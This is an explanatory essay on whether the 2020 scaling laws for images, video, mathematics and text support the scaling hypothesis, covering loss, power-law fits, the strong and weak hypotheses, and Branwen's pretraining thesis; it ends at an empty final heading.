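# Do similar scaling laws for images, video, mathematics and text show that scale produces general AI capability?

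## What is the scaling hypothesis, and what would count as evidence for it?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making neural networks larger and training them on more data with more computing power will make them generally capable, without new fundamental ideas. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. General capability means competence across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including new ones.

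The hypothesis drew wide attention in 2020, when researchers at OpenAI published two studies of how a network's prediction error falls as the network grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied text in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) then found curves of the same form for images, video and mathematics in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. Such curves are far from sufficient evidence of general capability, and arguments about the hypothesis often treat several separate claims as one, so some terms need defining.

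### Prediction and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is one element of a sequence, such as a piece of a word or one colour value of a pixel. For the opening "So long and thanks for", the example model in the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, and repeats this at each position in an enormous body of text. This first and broadest stage of training is called pretraining. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. The same procedure works on a picture once it has been converted into a sequence of tokens. A model that predicts each element from the ones before it is called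 an autoregressive model.

The score for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. If "all" comes next, the example model scores −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If "that" comes next, it scores about 2.53, because it gave "that" a probability of only about 0.08. A model that gave the true token a probability of 1 would score zero. Scores are measured in nats, units of information equal to about 1.44 bits each. The average score over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, and lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 3 nats means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens.

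Loss depends on how the data is split into tokens, so it is hard to compare between models that split text differently. Comparing loss per word piece with loss per colour value makes even less sense. Loss also doesn't directly measure how well a model does the tasks users care about. Jurafsky and Martin treat performance on downstream tasks, such as translation or question answering, as a separate measurement with its own tests. One of their examples is MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, including law and medicine.

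### Power laws and scaling laws

"Scale" covers three quantities: model size, data and training compute. Model size is the number of parameters, the values in the network that training adjusts. Data is the number of tokens in the training set. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which for these models is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. A model with one billion parameters that processes 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law when they increased any one of the three quantities and kept the other two from limiting performance.

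In a falling power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always divides the output by a fixed factor. For compute C the formula is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

where C₀ is a fitted constant and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls. For text, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.076 for model size, so that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. For compute the exponent was about 0.05. The table shows what that means for a model that starts at a loss of 6 nats, next to an invented case with an exponent of 0.2.

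| Training compute | Loss, exponent 0.05 | Loss, exponent 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10× | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 100× | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000× | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000× | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Each column makes a straight line on a chart where both axes are logarithmic. The returns diminish severely, though the straight line is easy to mistake for rapid progress. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) notes that, on the text curve, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. Because the returns diminish at a steady rate, a developer can estimate in advance how much the next increase in compute will reduce the loss.

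A pure power law heads towards zero, and a real loss cannot. Some of what people write is unpredictable from what came before, such as the digits of a stranger's telephone number. A fuller formula therefore adds a constant:

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, which researchers interpret as the randomness of the data. The rest is the reducible loss, which they interpret as the distance between the model's predictions and the true distribution. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats, of which 1 is irreducible, and the exponent is 0.05. Multiplying compute by a million halves the reducible part from 2 nats to 1, so the total falls only from 3 to 2. The curve for total loss bends even though the reducible part still follows its power law exactly.

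A scaling law is a fitted formula of this kind for how loss falls as model size, data or compute grows. Some of the fits are consistent across studies. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys compute scaling laws and reports that nearly all studies of language models find an exponent near 0.05 when they leave out the irreducible term. But according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the exponent can shift with how researchers prepare the data, and even the shape of the formula may partly be an artefact of how they fit it. The power law also covers only the middle of the three regions that Villalobos (2023) describes in *Scaling laws literature review*, between a start near random guessing and a plateau at the irreducible loss.

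### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

The idea behind the scaling hypothesis predates the scaling laws. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) argued that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, John McCarthy, had instead held that existing computers were sufficient and that theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a related conclusion from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, where general methods that exploit computation had overtaken methods built on human knowledge of the subject.

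The versions that people now argue over come from Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which he wrote after OpenAI released GPT-3. That language model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Under Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have a scalable architecture (network design) that they can apply fairly uniformly, they can "simply train ever larger" networks, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data and tasks. He compared this with biology, where human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains.

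He also described "what we might call" the weak scaling hypothesis, which was his reading, as an outsider, of the approach at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a rival to OpenAI's approach. On this view, researchers must find the right algorithms to reach general capability, in effect rebuilding a mammalian brain module by module. Each module will be large and expensive and will improve with scale, but researchers still have to invent it. More compute matters largely because it helps them search for the algorithms.

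Both camps expect large networks to matter and the parts to scale, but they disagree about whether the necessary parts already exist. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, framed the question similarly, telling the newsletter Big Technology that large foundation models (broadly trained networks that other systems build on) will be either a key component of the final system or the only one. When pressed to choose, he leaned towards needing one or two more big innovations.

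Later writers have made the distinction between the weak and strong hypotheses less clear. The AI safety textbook chapter *Scaling* defines the weak hypothesis as requiring only targeted improvements to remove particular bottlenecks, not fundamental breakthroughs. Someone who expects several years of ordinary engineering and no new ideas would hold the weak hypothesis by that definition, but would be much closer to the strong one by Branwen's. Branwen's wording better reflects the real disagreement, which is whether anything fundamental remains to be invented.

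### Four claims

Four claims tend to travel together under the name of the scaling hypothesis:

- The predictability claim: loss keeps falling along the fitted curve as scale grows.
- The breadth claim: the same holds for many kinds of data.
- The skill claim: falling loss brings useful skills.
- The sufficiency claim: general capability requires nothing except scale.

A scaling law directly measures how predictably loss falls with scale, but only over the range of sizes that researchers have trained. Showing that the pattern holds broadly requires a separate scaling law for each kind of data. To test whether lower loss brings greater skill, researchers must also measure performance on downstream tasks. No scaling law measures whether scale alone is enough to produce general capability.

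Predictability is the easiest of the four to test, because a curve fitted to small models gives a numerical forecast for a large one. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a test. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on in-house code that was absent from the training data. The prediction was accurate. A final loss well above the curve would have counted against the claim.

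Two complications make a missed prediction harder to interpret. First, a developer can blame a bad result on bad training, sometimes correctly. According to Villalobos, Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that better training choices improved on the 2020 laws for text. But a curve that researchers can redraw after every miss predicts nothing, so predictions registered before a run ends deserve more weight than curves fitted afterwards. Second, loss that levels off may have reached either the randomness in the data or the limit of what the architecture can learn, and the loss curve alone cannot show which. Henighan and colleagues interpret the constant in their laws as randomness, on the stated assumption that an infinitely large network of their type, with unlimited data, could model the data exactly.

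When Kaplan and colleagues published the text results, they wrote that they did not know which results depended on the structure of language and which were universal. They proposed images, audio and video as the next tests. If the same formula fit data unlike text well, with little change to the network, that would be evidence that the scaling pattern is broad. Evidence against it would be a kind of data on which loss stalled early or followed another formula however the researchers trained the model. The strength of the claim also matters, because two kinds of data can share a formula but have very different exponents. Halving the loss takes 32 times the compute at an exponent of 0.2, and about a million times at 0.05. A shared formula also doesn't show whether one model can learn all the kinds of data together.

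Kaplan and colleagues, who measured the curves, left the skill claim open. They called for research into whether lower loss leads to better performance on relevant language tasks, and warned that a smooth curve may hide abrupt changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, where a smooth total doesn't show which technologies produced it. The best evidence for the claim would be scores that rise as loss falls, by amounts forecast in advance, on tasks outside the training data. Evidence against it would be models whose scores stall or drop as their loss improves, or two models with equal loss and very different abilities. Contributors to a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize looked for tasks on which larger models do worse, and found some. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on one of them, so a counterexample at one scale may not hold at a larger one. Branwen's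 own doubts include the possibility that a model keeps lowering its loss by absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever reaching abstraction. He expects otherwise, arguing that the last small reductions in loss require the most intelligence.

The claim that scale is sufficient is the hardest to test, because it means that nothing else is needed. The first three claims could all be true and this one false, which is roughly the weak scaling hypothesis. More scaling laws, however clean, therefore cannot settle the dispute between the weak and strong camps. A generally capable system that differed from its predecessors only in size, data and compute would favour the strong hypothesis. It would count against that hypothesis if a particular ability stayed missing through large increases in scale and then appeared with a new idea.

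Both observations are difficult to make in practice because developers change their methods and scale at the same time. Forethought cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends raise effective compute (compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) about twelvefold a year. People also disagree about which changes count as new ideas. The *Scaling* chapter lists DeepMind's safety team among the supporters of the strong hypothesis, but the recipe it quotes from the team adds a training stage based on human feedback to a scaled-up network.

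The word "enough" also needs a limit. Branwen allowed that the necessary training might require more text than exists, or networks impossibly larger than any in use. GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. If general capability required ten more increases of that size, the strong hypothesis would be true but of no practical use to anyone trying to build such a system.

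## What did the 2020 experiments find in images, video, mathematics and text?

Researchers had found power laws in several kinds of data before OpenAI's two studies. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu Research, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), tested machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on random subsets of each training set, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched at each size for the network that did best on held-out examples. In all four fields, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data once there was enough of it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, networks trained on fewer than about 25 images per class did no better than guessing.

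The exponents differed widely between fields. They were about 0.07 for predicting words, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech and 0.35 for the loss of the image classifiers, while most theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Within a field, changing the network design moved the whole curve up or down but barely changed the exponent. Changing the error measure could affect the exponent more. For the same image classifiers, it was 0.31 when only the top guess counted and 0.49 when any of the top five guesses counted.

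Hestness and colleagues used different networks for different fields. For text, Kaplan and colleagues concentrated on the Transformer, a network in which the calculation at each position draws on earlier positions, with learned weights that set how much each one contributes. With the number of parameters fixed, varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. However, the type of network made a difference. LSTMs, an older design that reads a text in order and keeps a running memory, matched Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones.

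### One architecture, several kinds of data

Henighan and colleagues trained Transformers on the same task, predicting the next token, with different kinds of data. The table shows what the models learned to predict.

| Data | Source | Tokens in one sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Images | About 100 million web photographs, shrunk to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels | 192 to 3,072 colour values |
| Compressed images | The same photographs at 64×64 pixels | 256 or 1,024 codes |
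| Video | About 700,000 clips, 100 hours in total | 4,096 codes, covering 16 frames |
| Images with captions | Pairs from the web, at 32×32 pixels | 3,072 colour values and 128 text tokens |
| Mathematics | Problems that a program generated | 512 characters |

An 8×8 image has 64 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, which makes 192 tokens. For the compressed images and the video, a separate network first replaced small patches of each picture with codes from a fixed list. The video clips averaged about half a second.

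The mathematics problems covered algebra, arithmetic, calculus, probability and several other topics. The models read them as plain text, one character at a time, and only the answers counted towards the loss. Henighan and colleagues included mathematics because it seemed unlike the other data. A model has to carry out a procedure to reach the one correct answer, whereas a picture or a sentence has many plausible continuations. For text, they reused results from Kaplan and colleagues and from GPT-3.

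The new models ranged from about 10,000 parameters to 3 billion, though the largest size was not used for every kind of data. The models for images, video and mathematics were nearly identical apart from sequence length, but they still needed some tuning. Images and mathematics worked best with networks at least ten times deeper, relative to their width, than the best language models. To save compute, the image and video models also used only some of the earlier positions at each step.

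### What the two terms of the formula mean

The power law plus a constant, introduced earlier for compute, fitted each kind of data:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x can be the number of parameters, the training compute or, in a few of the experiments, the amount of data. Henighan and colleagues fitted L∞, x₀ and α separately for each case. Their reading of the constant as randomness, and of the rest as the model's distance from the true distribution, rests on a standard identity from information theory. If P is the true distribution of the data and Q is the model's distribution, then

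loss = S(P) + D(P‖Q)

The term S(P) is the entropy of the data, the average of −ln P over examples drawn from P, and equals the loss of a perfect model. The term D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over the same examples. It is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities Q instead of the true probabilities P, and it is zero only when the two match.

A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss of a fair coin has an average loss of about 1.20 nats per toss. Even a perfect model would lose 0.69 nats per toss, the entropy of a fair coin, because the tosses are unpredictable. The remaining 0.51 nats is the KL divergence, which better training could remove.

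The identity is exact, but the constant in a fitted curve equals the entropy only if, as assumed earlier, an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data could model the data exactly. The image results support this assumption. For 16×16 images, Henighan and colleagues found a constant of about 2,013 nats per image when they fitted the loss against data and 2,023 when they fitted it against compute. For 8×8 images, the constants were 599 and 602, and the losses of models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of them.

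In mathematics, the question fully determines the answer, so the true entropy is zero, yet the fits gave constants of 0.28 nats per token for model size and 0.14 for compute. The test problems in those fits were harder than any in the training data, so the constants probably arose because the models did not fully generalize to harder problems.

### The same form at different rates

The power-law term halves each time compute grows by a factor of 2^(1/α). The table applies this to the compute exponents that Henighan and colleagues report.

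| Data | Constant (nats per token) | Compute exponent α | Compute needed to halve the power-law term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | none fitted | 0.048 | about 1.9 million times |
| Images, 32×32 | 2.21 | 0.10 | about 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | about 140 times |
| Mathematics | 0.14 | 0.17 | about 59 times |
| Images, 8×8 | 3.13 | 0.19 | about 38 times |

Models of the different kinds of data follow the same formula but improve at different rates, and the rates don't sort neatly by modality. The same photographs gave exponents of 0.19 at 8×8 pixels, 0.16 at 16×16 and 0.10 at 32×32. The exponents for video and mathematics fall within that range. A smooth curve can also reliably predict that a goal is out of reach. By Henighan and colleagues' fits, a near-perfect image model, one within one nat per image of the formula's constant, would take about 1,900 petaflop-days of compute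 (each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations) at 8×8 pixels, 1.7 × 10¹⁰ at 16×16 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ at 32×32.

The language row is not directly comparable with the others because its fit had no constant. Even with data from the largest GPT-3 models, Henighan and colleagues could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of language. The figure of 1.9 million is therefore the compute needed to halve the whole loss, while the other rows cover only the part above the constant. The whole loss shrinks more slowly than its reducible part, so leaving out a constant makes progress look slower.

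A recent set of experiments gives an idea of how much this matters. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted text, vision and audio with a constant for each and separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

For text, the constant E was 1.91 nats, and the exponents for parameters (α) and tokens (β) were both 0.34. If compute is proportional to parameters (N) times tokens (D), and a developer divides it optimally between them, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of αβ / (α + β), which is 0.17 here. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 59 times the compute, the same as in the 2020 mathematics experiments. The same calculation gives about 16 times for vision and 33 times for audio.

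The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Khandelwal and colleagues used different tokens and a different type of Transformer, and their vision loss included the text of captions. Still, the missing constant probably explains much of the gap between language and the other rows of the 2020 table. In the newer fits, the rates differ by a factor of about four rather than tens of thousands.

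Henighan and colleagues were more surprised that the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.7 for every kind of data. Later work revised this exponent.

### Evidence about skills

Most of these measurements concern loss, but a few give evidence on whether lower loss brings useful abilities. The best known involves image classification. Henighan and colleagues took the models that had learned to predict 32×32 images and replaced the final layer with a simple classifier. They then fine-tuned each model, training it further on the narrower task of naming the contents of ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. For comparison, they trained identical models on ImageNet from scratch.

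Pretraining helped the larger models a lot but the smallest hardly at all. Among the pretrained models, classification loss and error rate fell as a power law in model size, with no sign of levelling off. They kept falling past 10 million parameters, where the loss on predicting images had begun to flatten. Large networks trained from scratch overfitted, meaning they fitted their training images too closely and did worse on new ones, so size alone doesn't explain the gains.

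The curve flattens partly because the loss is counted per token. The fitted curve for 32×32 images falls only from about 2.41 to 2.32 nats per token as a model grows from 10 million to a billion parameters. But an image has 3,072 tokens, so the loss for a whole image falls by almost 300 nats. Henighan and colleagues concluded that much of an image's meaning may lie in the last few bits above the constant. They also offered a less striking interpretation, that pretraining guards against overfitting. Either way, a loss curve that looks nearly flat is poor evidence that larger models have stopped becoming more useful. All the models were fine-tuned on labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that they could classify images without it.

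Later work on the same kind of model supports the link between pixel prediction and classification. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe experiments at Google DeepMind on images of up to 64×64 pixels. They used trends from smaller runs to forecast that a model with five times the compute would reach 46.39 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, and it reached 46.41 per cent. But the best use of a given amount of compute depended on the goal. Filling in the missing half of a picture well required data to grow faster with compute than minimising prediction loss did, so the model with the lowest loss was not the best at this task. They also projected that pixel prediction would need about 10²⁴ operations to reach 80 per cent classification accuracy, roughly 2,000 times what an established training method uses for a similar result.

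In the mathematics experiments, Henighan and colleagues tested whether larger models do better on problems outside the training range. They trained the models on generated problems with difficulty settings from 3 to 10, then tested them on settings from 1 to 19. Larger models did better at every level, including those above 10. But models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

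Scale therefore improved extrapolation in this setting, but only by lowering the training loss. This counts against the idea that large models gain a separate ability to extrapolate. It also supports using loss to summarize ability, since within this narrow field a model's training loss was nearly enough to predict its results on harder problems. Kaplan and colleagues had found something similar in text. They trained models on web pages, and the models' loss on books and Wikipedia depended almost entirely on their loss on web pages, though it was higher by a roughly constant amount.

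Two types of probability problem in the harder mathematics test were an exception. On these, larger models had a worse loss than some smaller ones but gave more correct answers. This can happen when a model becomes very confident, because a few confident mistakes raise the average loss sharply. Henighan and colleagues left both types out of the main fits because they would have dominated the trend. The smooth curve for mathematics therefore covers only problem types on which loss and accuracy improved together.

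The 2020 experiments also included individual questions put to GPT-3 models of different sizes. When asked for 6 times 4, the smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones gave more weight to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. When asked about the first and second presidents of the United States, mid-sized models favoured George Washington both times, and only larger ones distinguished between the two questions. The probability of the right answer rose smoothly while the type of mistake changed in recognisable stages. These single examples illustrate how a smooth curve can hide a change in ability, but they don't show how common that is.

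The caption experiments gave the least encouraging forecast. Henighan and colleagues measured how much a caption helped a model predict a picture by comparing the model's loss on the picture after its caption with the loss after a blank caption. For models with about a billion parameters, the difference was around 8 nats per image. They divided this difference by the model's loss on the caption text, which estimates how much information the caption contains, and found that the largest models used about 10 per cent of that information.

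That share grew with the logarithm of model size, so multiplying the parameters by a fixed factor added a fixed amount to it. Henighan and colleagues projected that reaching 20 per cent would take about 3 trillion parameters, some 3,000 times as many. By the same formula, 30 per cent would take another factor of 3,000, or about nine quadrillion parameters. Even a perfect model would not reach 100 per cent, because many captions on the web have little to do with their pictures. The measurement is also sensitive to how the models are trained, and the estimated information was about twice as large without extra training to accustom them to blank captions. Even so, the models' use of the connection between words and pictures improved very slowly, while their loss in predicting the pictures fell steadily.

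### Limits of the experiments

The images were tiny, with a 32×32 picture about the size of a desktop icon, and the models came close to the estimated floor only at 8×8 pixels. Expecting larger images to follow the formula all the way down was an extrapolation. The video dataset was also small, and its half-second clips contain some movement but very little of the cause and effect in a longer scene. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits a power law plus a constant to a much larger body of video, using models that generate video by gradually turning noise into pictures. The formula therefore isn't limited to autoregressive models or to 100 hours of clips, although driving scenes are a narrow subject.

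The mathematics problems were generated from templates, and a model only had to produce the final answer. Far fewer of the distinct problems were easy than hard, so the models trained on many of the easy ones repeatedly and may have memorised them. Training loss followed a power law less closely than loss on the harder test problems. These results are evidence about learning a fixed set of procedures, but they provide little evidence about proofs or unfamiliar mathematics.

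Using one architecture made the kinds of data easier to compare, but the experiments could not separate what is general about learning from what is particular to Transformers. Hestness and colleagues had earlier found power laws in networks of several other designs, which suggests that power laws are not particular to Transformers.

Each network except the caption models learned a single kind of data. Henighan and colleagues trained separate text-to-image and image-to-text models because models that handled both directions did poorly in early trials. Khandelwal and colleagues later trained models on text, vision and audio together and found that text and vision interfered with each other. According to their fit, adding 100 billion vision tokens to a trillion text tokens harms the learning of text as much as removing about 51 billion text tokens.

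The last limit is a contradiction that both OpenAI teams pointed out in their own results. Kaplan and colleagues had one law for how loss falls with compute and another for how it falls with data. They estimated that making the best use of ten times the compute requires only about 1.8 times the data. Under the data law, that much extra data can lower the loss by at most about 5 per cent, but the compute law predicts a fall of about 11 per cent. If both trends continue, the loss predicted by the compute law eventually drops below the minimum possible under the data law.

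Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the compute and data trends would cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text. Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict between trends in small images. They suggested that larger models learn more from each example until they reach the limit set by the data law, where the compute curve would bend to follow it. They did not know whether this was right, and changing a single exponent by 5 per cent moved the crossing a long way. At least one of the trends has to fail at or before the crossing, however well the 2020 curves fitted the models that the researchers had trained.

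## How does the argument from similar curves to general capability run?

Proponents of the scaling hypothesis made this argument in essays, interviews and the discussion sections of papers, and never set it out as a formal proof. Its strongest version has five premises:

1. Breadth: loss falls along the same form of curve for images, video, mathematics and text, so GPT-3's success was not peculiar to language.
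2. One architecture: the Transformer can learn all these kinds of data with only small adjustments.
3. No early plateau: loss keeps falling with scale until it nears the randomness of the data.
4. Skill: predicting varied data well requires the skills that produced the data.
5. Integration: one system can learn all the kinds of data and combine the skills it gains from them.

The conclusion is that a large enough system of the existing type will become generally capable without new fundamental ideas. The cross-modality experiments directly support the premises about breadth, architecture and plateaus, at the sizes that researchers tested. Proponents need other evidence for the claims about skill and integration, and for the final step, that scale is enough.

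### Why results beyond text mattered

Until October 2020, a sceptic could attribute GPT-3's abilities to the nature of text. People write to convey ideas, so text packs a lot of knowledge into few symbols. Scale might therefore have worked for text without working for images or video.

Dario Amodei, a co-author of both OpenAI studies and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, once had a similar worry about speech. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he recalled that when he worked on speech recognition at Baidu a decade earlier, networks improved whenever he made them larger, used more data or trained them for longer. He thought this might be a quirk of speech, but became convinced that language would work the same way because of OpenAI's first GPT model. He said the later results for images, video, captions and mathematics "all had the same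 pattern." He added that Anthropic had since seen similar scaling laws in later stages of training and in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Gwern Branwen drew the same lesson when the study appeared. In his newsletter *October 2020 News* (2020), he wrote that GPT-3 "was not a fluke nor language-specific". He noted that every modality tested scaled cleanly and in the same way, and that the pretrained models could then be used for image classification. His comment ended, "GPT-3 all the things!" Branwen had first written his essay on the scaling hypothesis that May, so the study tested a view he already held and could have contradicted it.

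Two further findings strengthen the case for breadth. A smooth average can conceal many different trends, so Henighan and colleagues measured the loss of models of different sizes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen images. On nearly every image, the loss fell with model size as a power law plus a constant, just as the average did. A quick check on passages of text gave the same result.

"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" also reports how loss changes within a single sequence. In text and video, prediction improves in a regular way as the model sees more of the sequence. Images do not show this pattern, and their loss is highest for the first pixels and near the centre. The kinds of data therefore differ in structure, but the curves relating loss to model size and compute have the same form.

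### One architecture and no plateau

The premise about architecture matters to the dispute between the strong and weak scaling hypotheses. On the weak view, researchers must invent a separate component for each major ability. In their discussion section, Henighan and colleagues observed that machine-learning researchers often identify a specific deficiency and fix it by changing the model or the training algorithm. They suggested that many capabilities may instead "simply lie on a spectrum that can be continuously unlocked with increasing scale".

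They introduced this idea with the word "perhaps", and the evidence they cited came from text, where GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called meta-learning. The curves for images, video and mathematics show that one design can learn to predict several kinds of data, but not that it can do everything an intelligent system needs to do. Branwen's list of the basic problems that every animal brain solves includes exploration, long-term memory and learning which actions bring rewards. None of the 2020 experiments tested these, because the models learned to predict examples and didn't have to act.

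The evidence on plateaus covers much larger models for text than for other kinds of data. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen admits he had suspected that the curves were starting to bend and that growth beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size, and he saw no noticeable change in the trend. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he wrote that the curves still had not bent. For images, video and mathematics, the premise relies more on extrapolation.

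Amodei offered an explanation, which he called "pure speculation", for why the curves are so smooth. Language contains a few very common patterns, such as the frequency of "the", and many rarer ones. A small network learns only the common patterns. A somewhat larger one learns to write sensible sentences but not sensible paragraphs, and each further increase in size lets the network learn more of the rarer patterns. If the patterns become rarer at a steady rate, the loss will fall smoothly as the network grows. Amodei compared this to electrical noise, in which small and large fluctuations follow a similarly regular distribution.

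He also acknowledged that people have "nothing but inductive inference" as grounds for expecting the next two years to resemble the last ten. He said models might stop improving for a reason that nobody understands, or might need a new architecture. He called his belief that there is no ceiling below human ability a "strong instinct".

Amodei compared network size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops if any of them runs out. A plateau might therefore mean only that a developer enlarged the network without adding enough data. The point is reasonable, but it makes the premise harder to refute, because a proponent can blame almost any plateau on a missing ingredient.

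### Why good prediction should require skill

The argument needs a link between loss and ability, and Branwen supplies one that he calls the pretraining thesis. Human writing and video depend on logic, causality, history and the fact that objects still exist when out of sight. A model can predict some of this material from simple statistics, but once it has learned the easy patterns, it can reduce its loss further only by learning the hard ones.

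He illustrates the process with a model that predicts text one character at a time. He chose rough figures for it, in bits per character, drawing on his experience with small networks.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: it treats all 256 possible byte values as equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Words, spelling and punctuation |
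| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person who is guessing the next character |

At 2 bits, the model has covered more than four-fifths of the distance from 8 bits to 0.7, but its sentences have only begun to make sense. Most of what people would call understanding has to come between 2 bits and 0.7.

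Branwen's example of gendered pronouns shows why. He compares "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream" with the same sentence using "he", a difference any reader notices. Suppose one model guesses between "he" and "she" at random, while another always gets it right. The first gives the correct pronoun a probability of one half, so its loss on that word is 1 bit, while the second's loss is zero. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character. Branwen puts it at less than 0.02. In ordinary prose, where such a choice might come up once in 1,000 characters, the difference would be only 0.001 bits per character.

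A skill lowers the average loss by the number of bits it saves each time it matters, multiplied by how often it matters. How important people consider the skill makes no difference. Knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, or remembering ten sentences later that a character has died, changes the average even less than the pronouns do. Branwen concludes that the final few bits are the most valuable and require the most intelligence. He compares them to the rare decisions in a person's life, since nearly everyone handles a tea mug competently but one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison.

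A model might still find a shortcut, for instance by memorising sums instead of learning to add. Branwen argues that shortcuts stop working when the data is large and varied enough. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take, so it memorises first. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and eventually the simplest way to predict them all is to do arithmetic. On this account, scale helps because more data makes shortcuts fail and a larger network has room for the general method.

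Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same case in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. To predict the next token well, he said, a model has to "understand the underlying reality" that produced it. For text, that reality includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He also argued that a good enough predictor could surpass the people it learned from. If a user asked what someone with far greater insight would do, it could extrapolate from ordinary people, even if no such person had ever existed.

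The cross-modality study gives the skill premise some indirect support. Image classification kept improving after the loss on predicting images had begun to flatten, which fits the argument about the last bits. But the premise is much more secure for perfect prediction than for the imperfect prediction of real models. A perfect predictor of human writing would have to answer every question in it as well as the writer did. At any higher loss, some skills will be missing, and we can't tell which ones from the average loss.

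The pronoun calculation makes this problem worse. If mastering pronouns lowers the loss by 0.014 bits, memorising a batch of celebrity birthdays might lower it by as much. Training also does little to teach a model a skill that rarely improves its predictions. Branwen acknowledges in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that a GPT model will memorise an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning.

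### Branwen's own doubts

Branwen calls the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but says it never convinced him because it felt too much like a magic trick. Computer scientists already knew of algorithms that solve every problem in theory, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. Some would need a computer larger than the universe, and sequence prediction could have been just as impractical. He also worried that there might be too little text, that networks might only ever absorb facts, or that abstraction might require an entirely different architecture. If it did, existing models would level off at poor performance however large they became.

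GPT-3 changed his mind because it learned to follow directions and pick up new tasks as its loss fell. That evidence came from text, and the later curves for images and video could not have replaced it. He also could not tell from it which skills would come next. He calculated that a thousand times more compute would cut GPT-3's loss by about 30 per cent, but when he asked what abilities that would bring, he answered, "I don't know," and he knew of nobody else who could say.

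### From separate models to one general system

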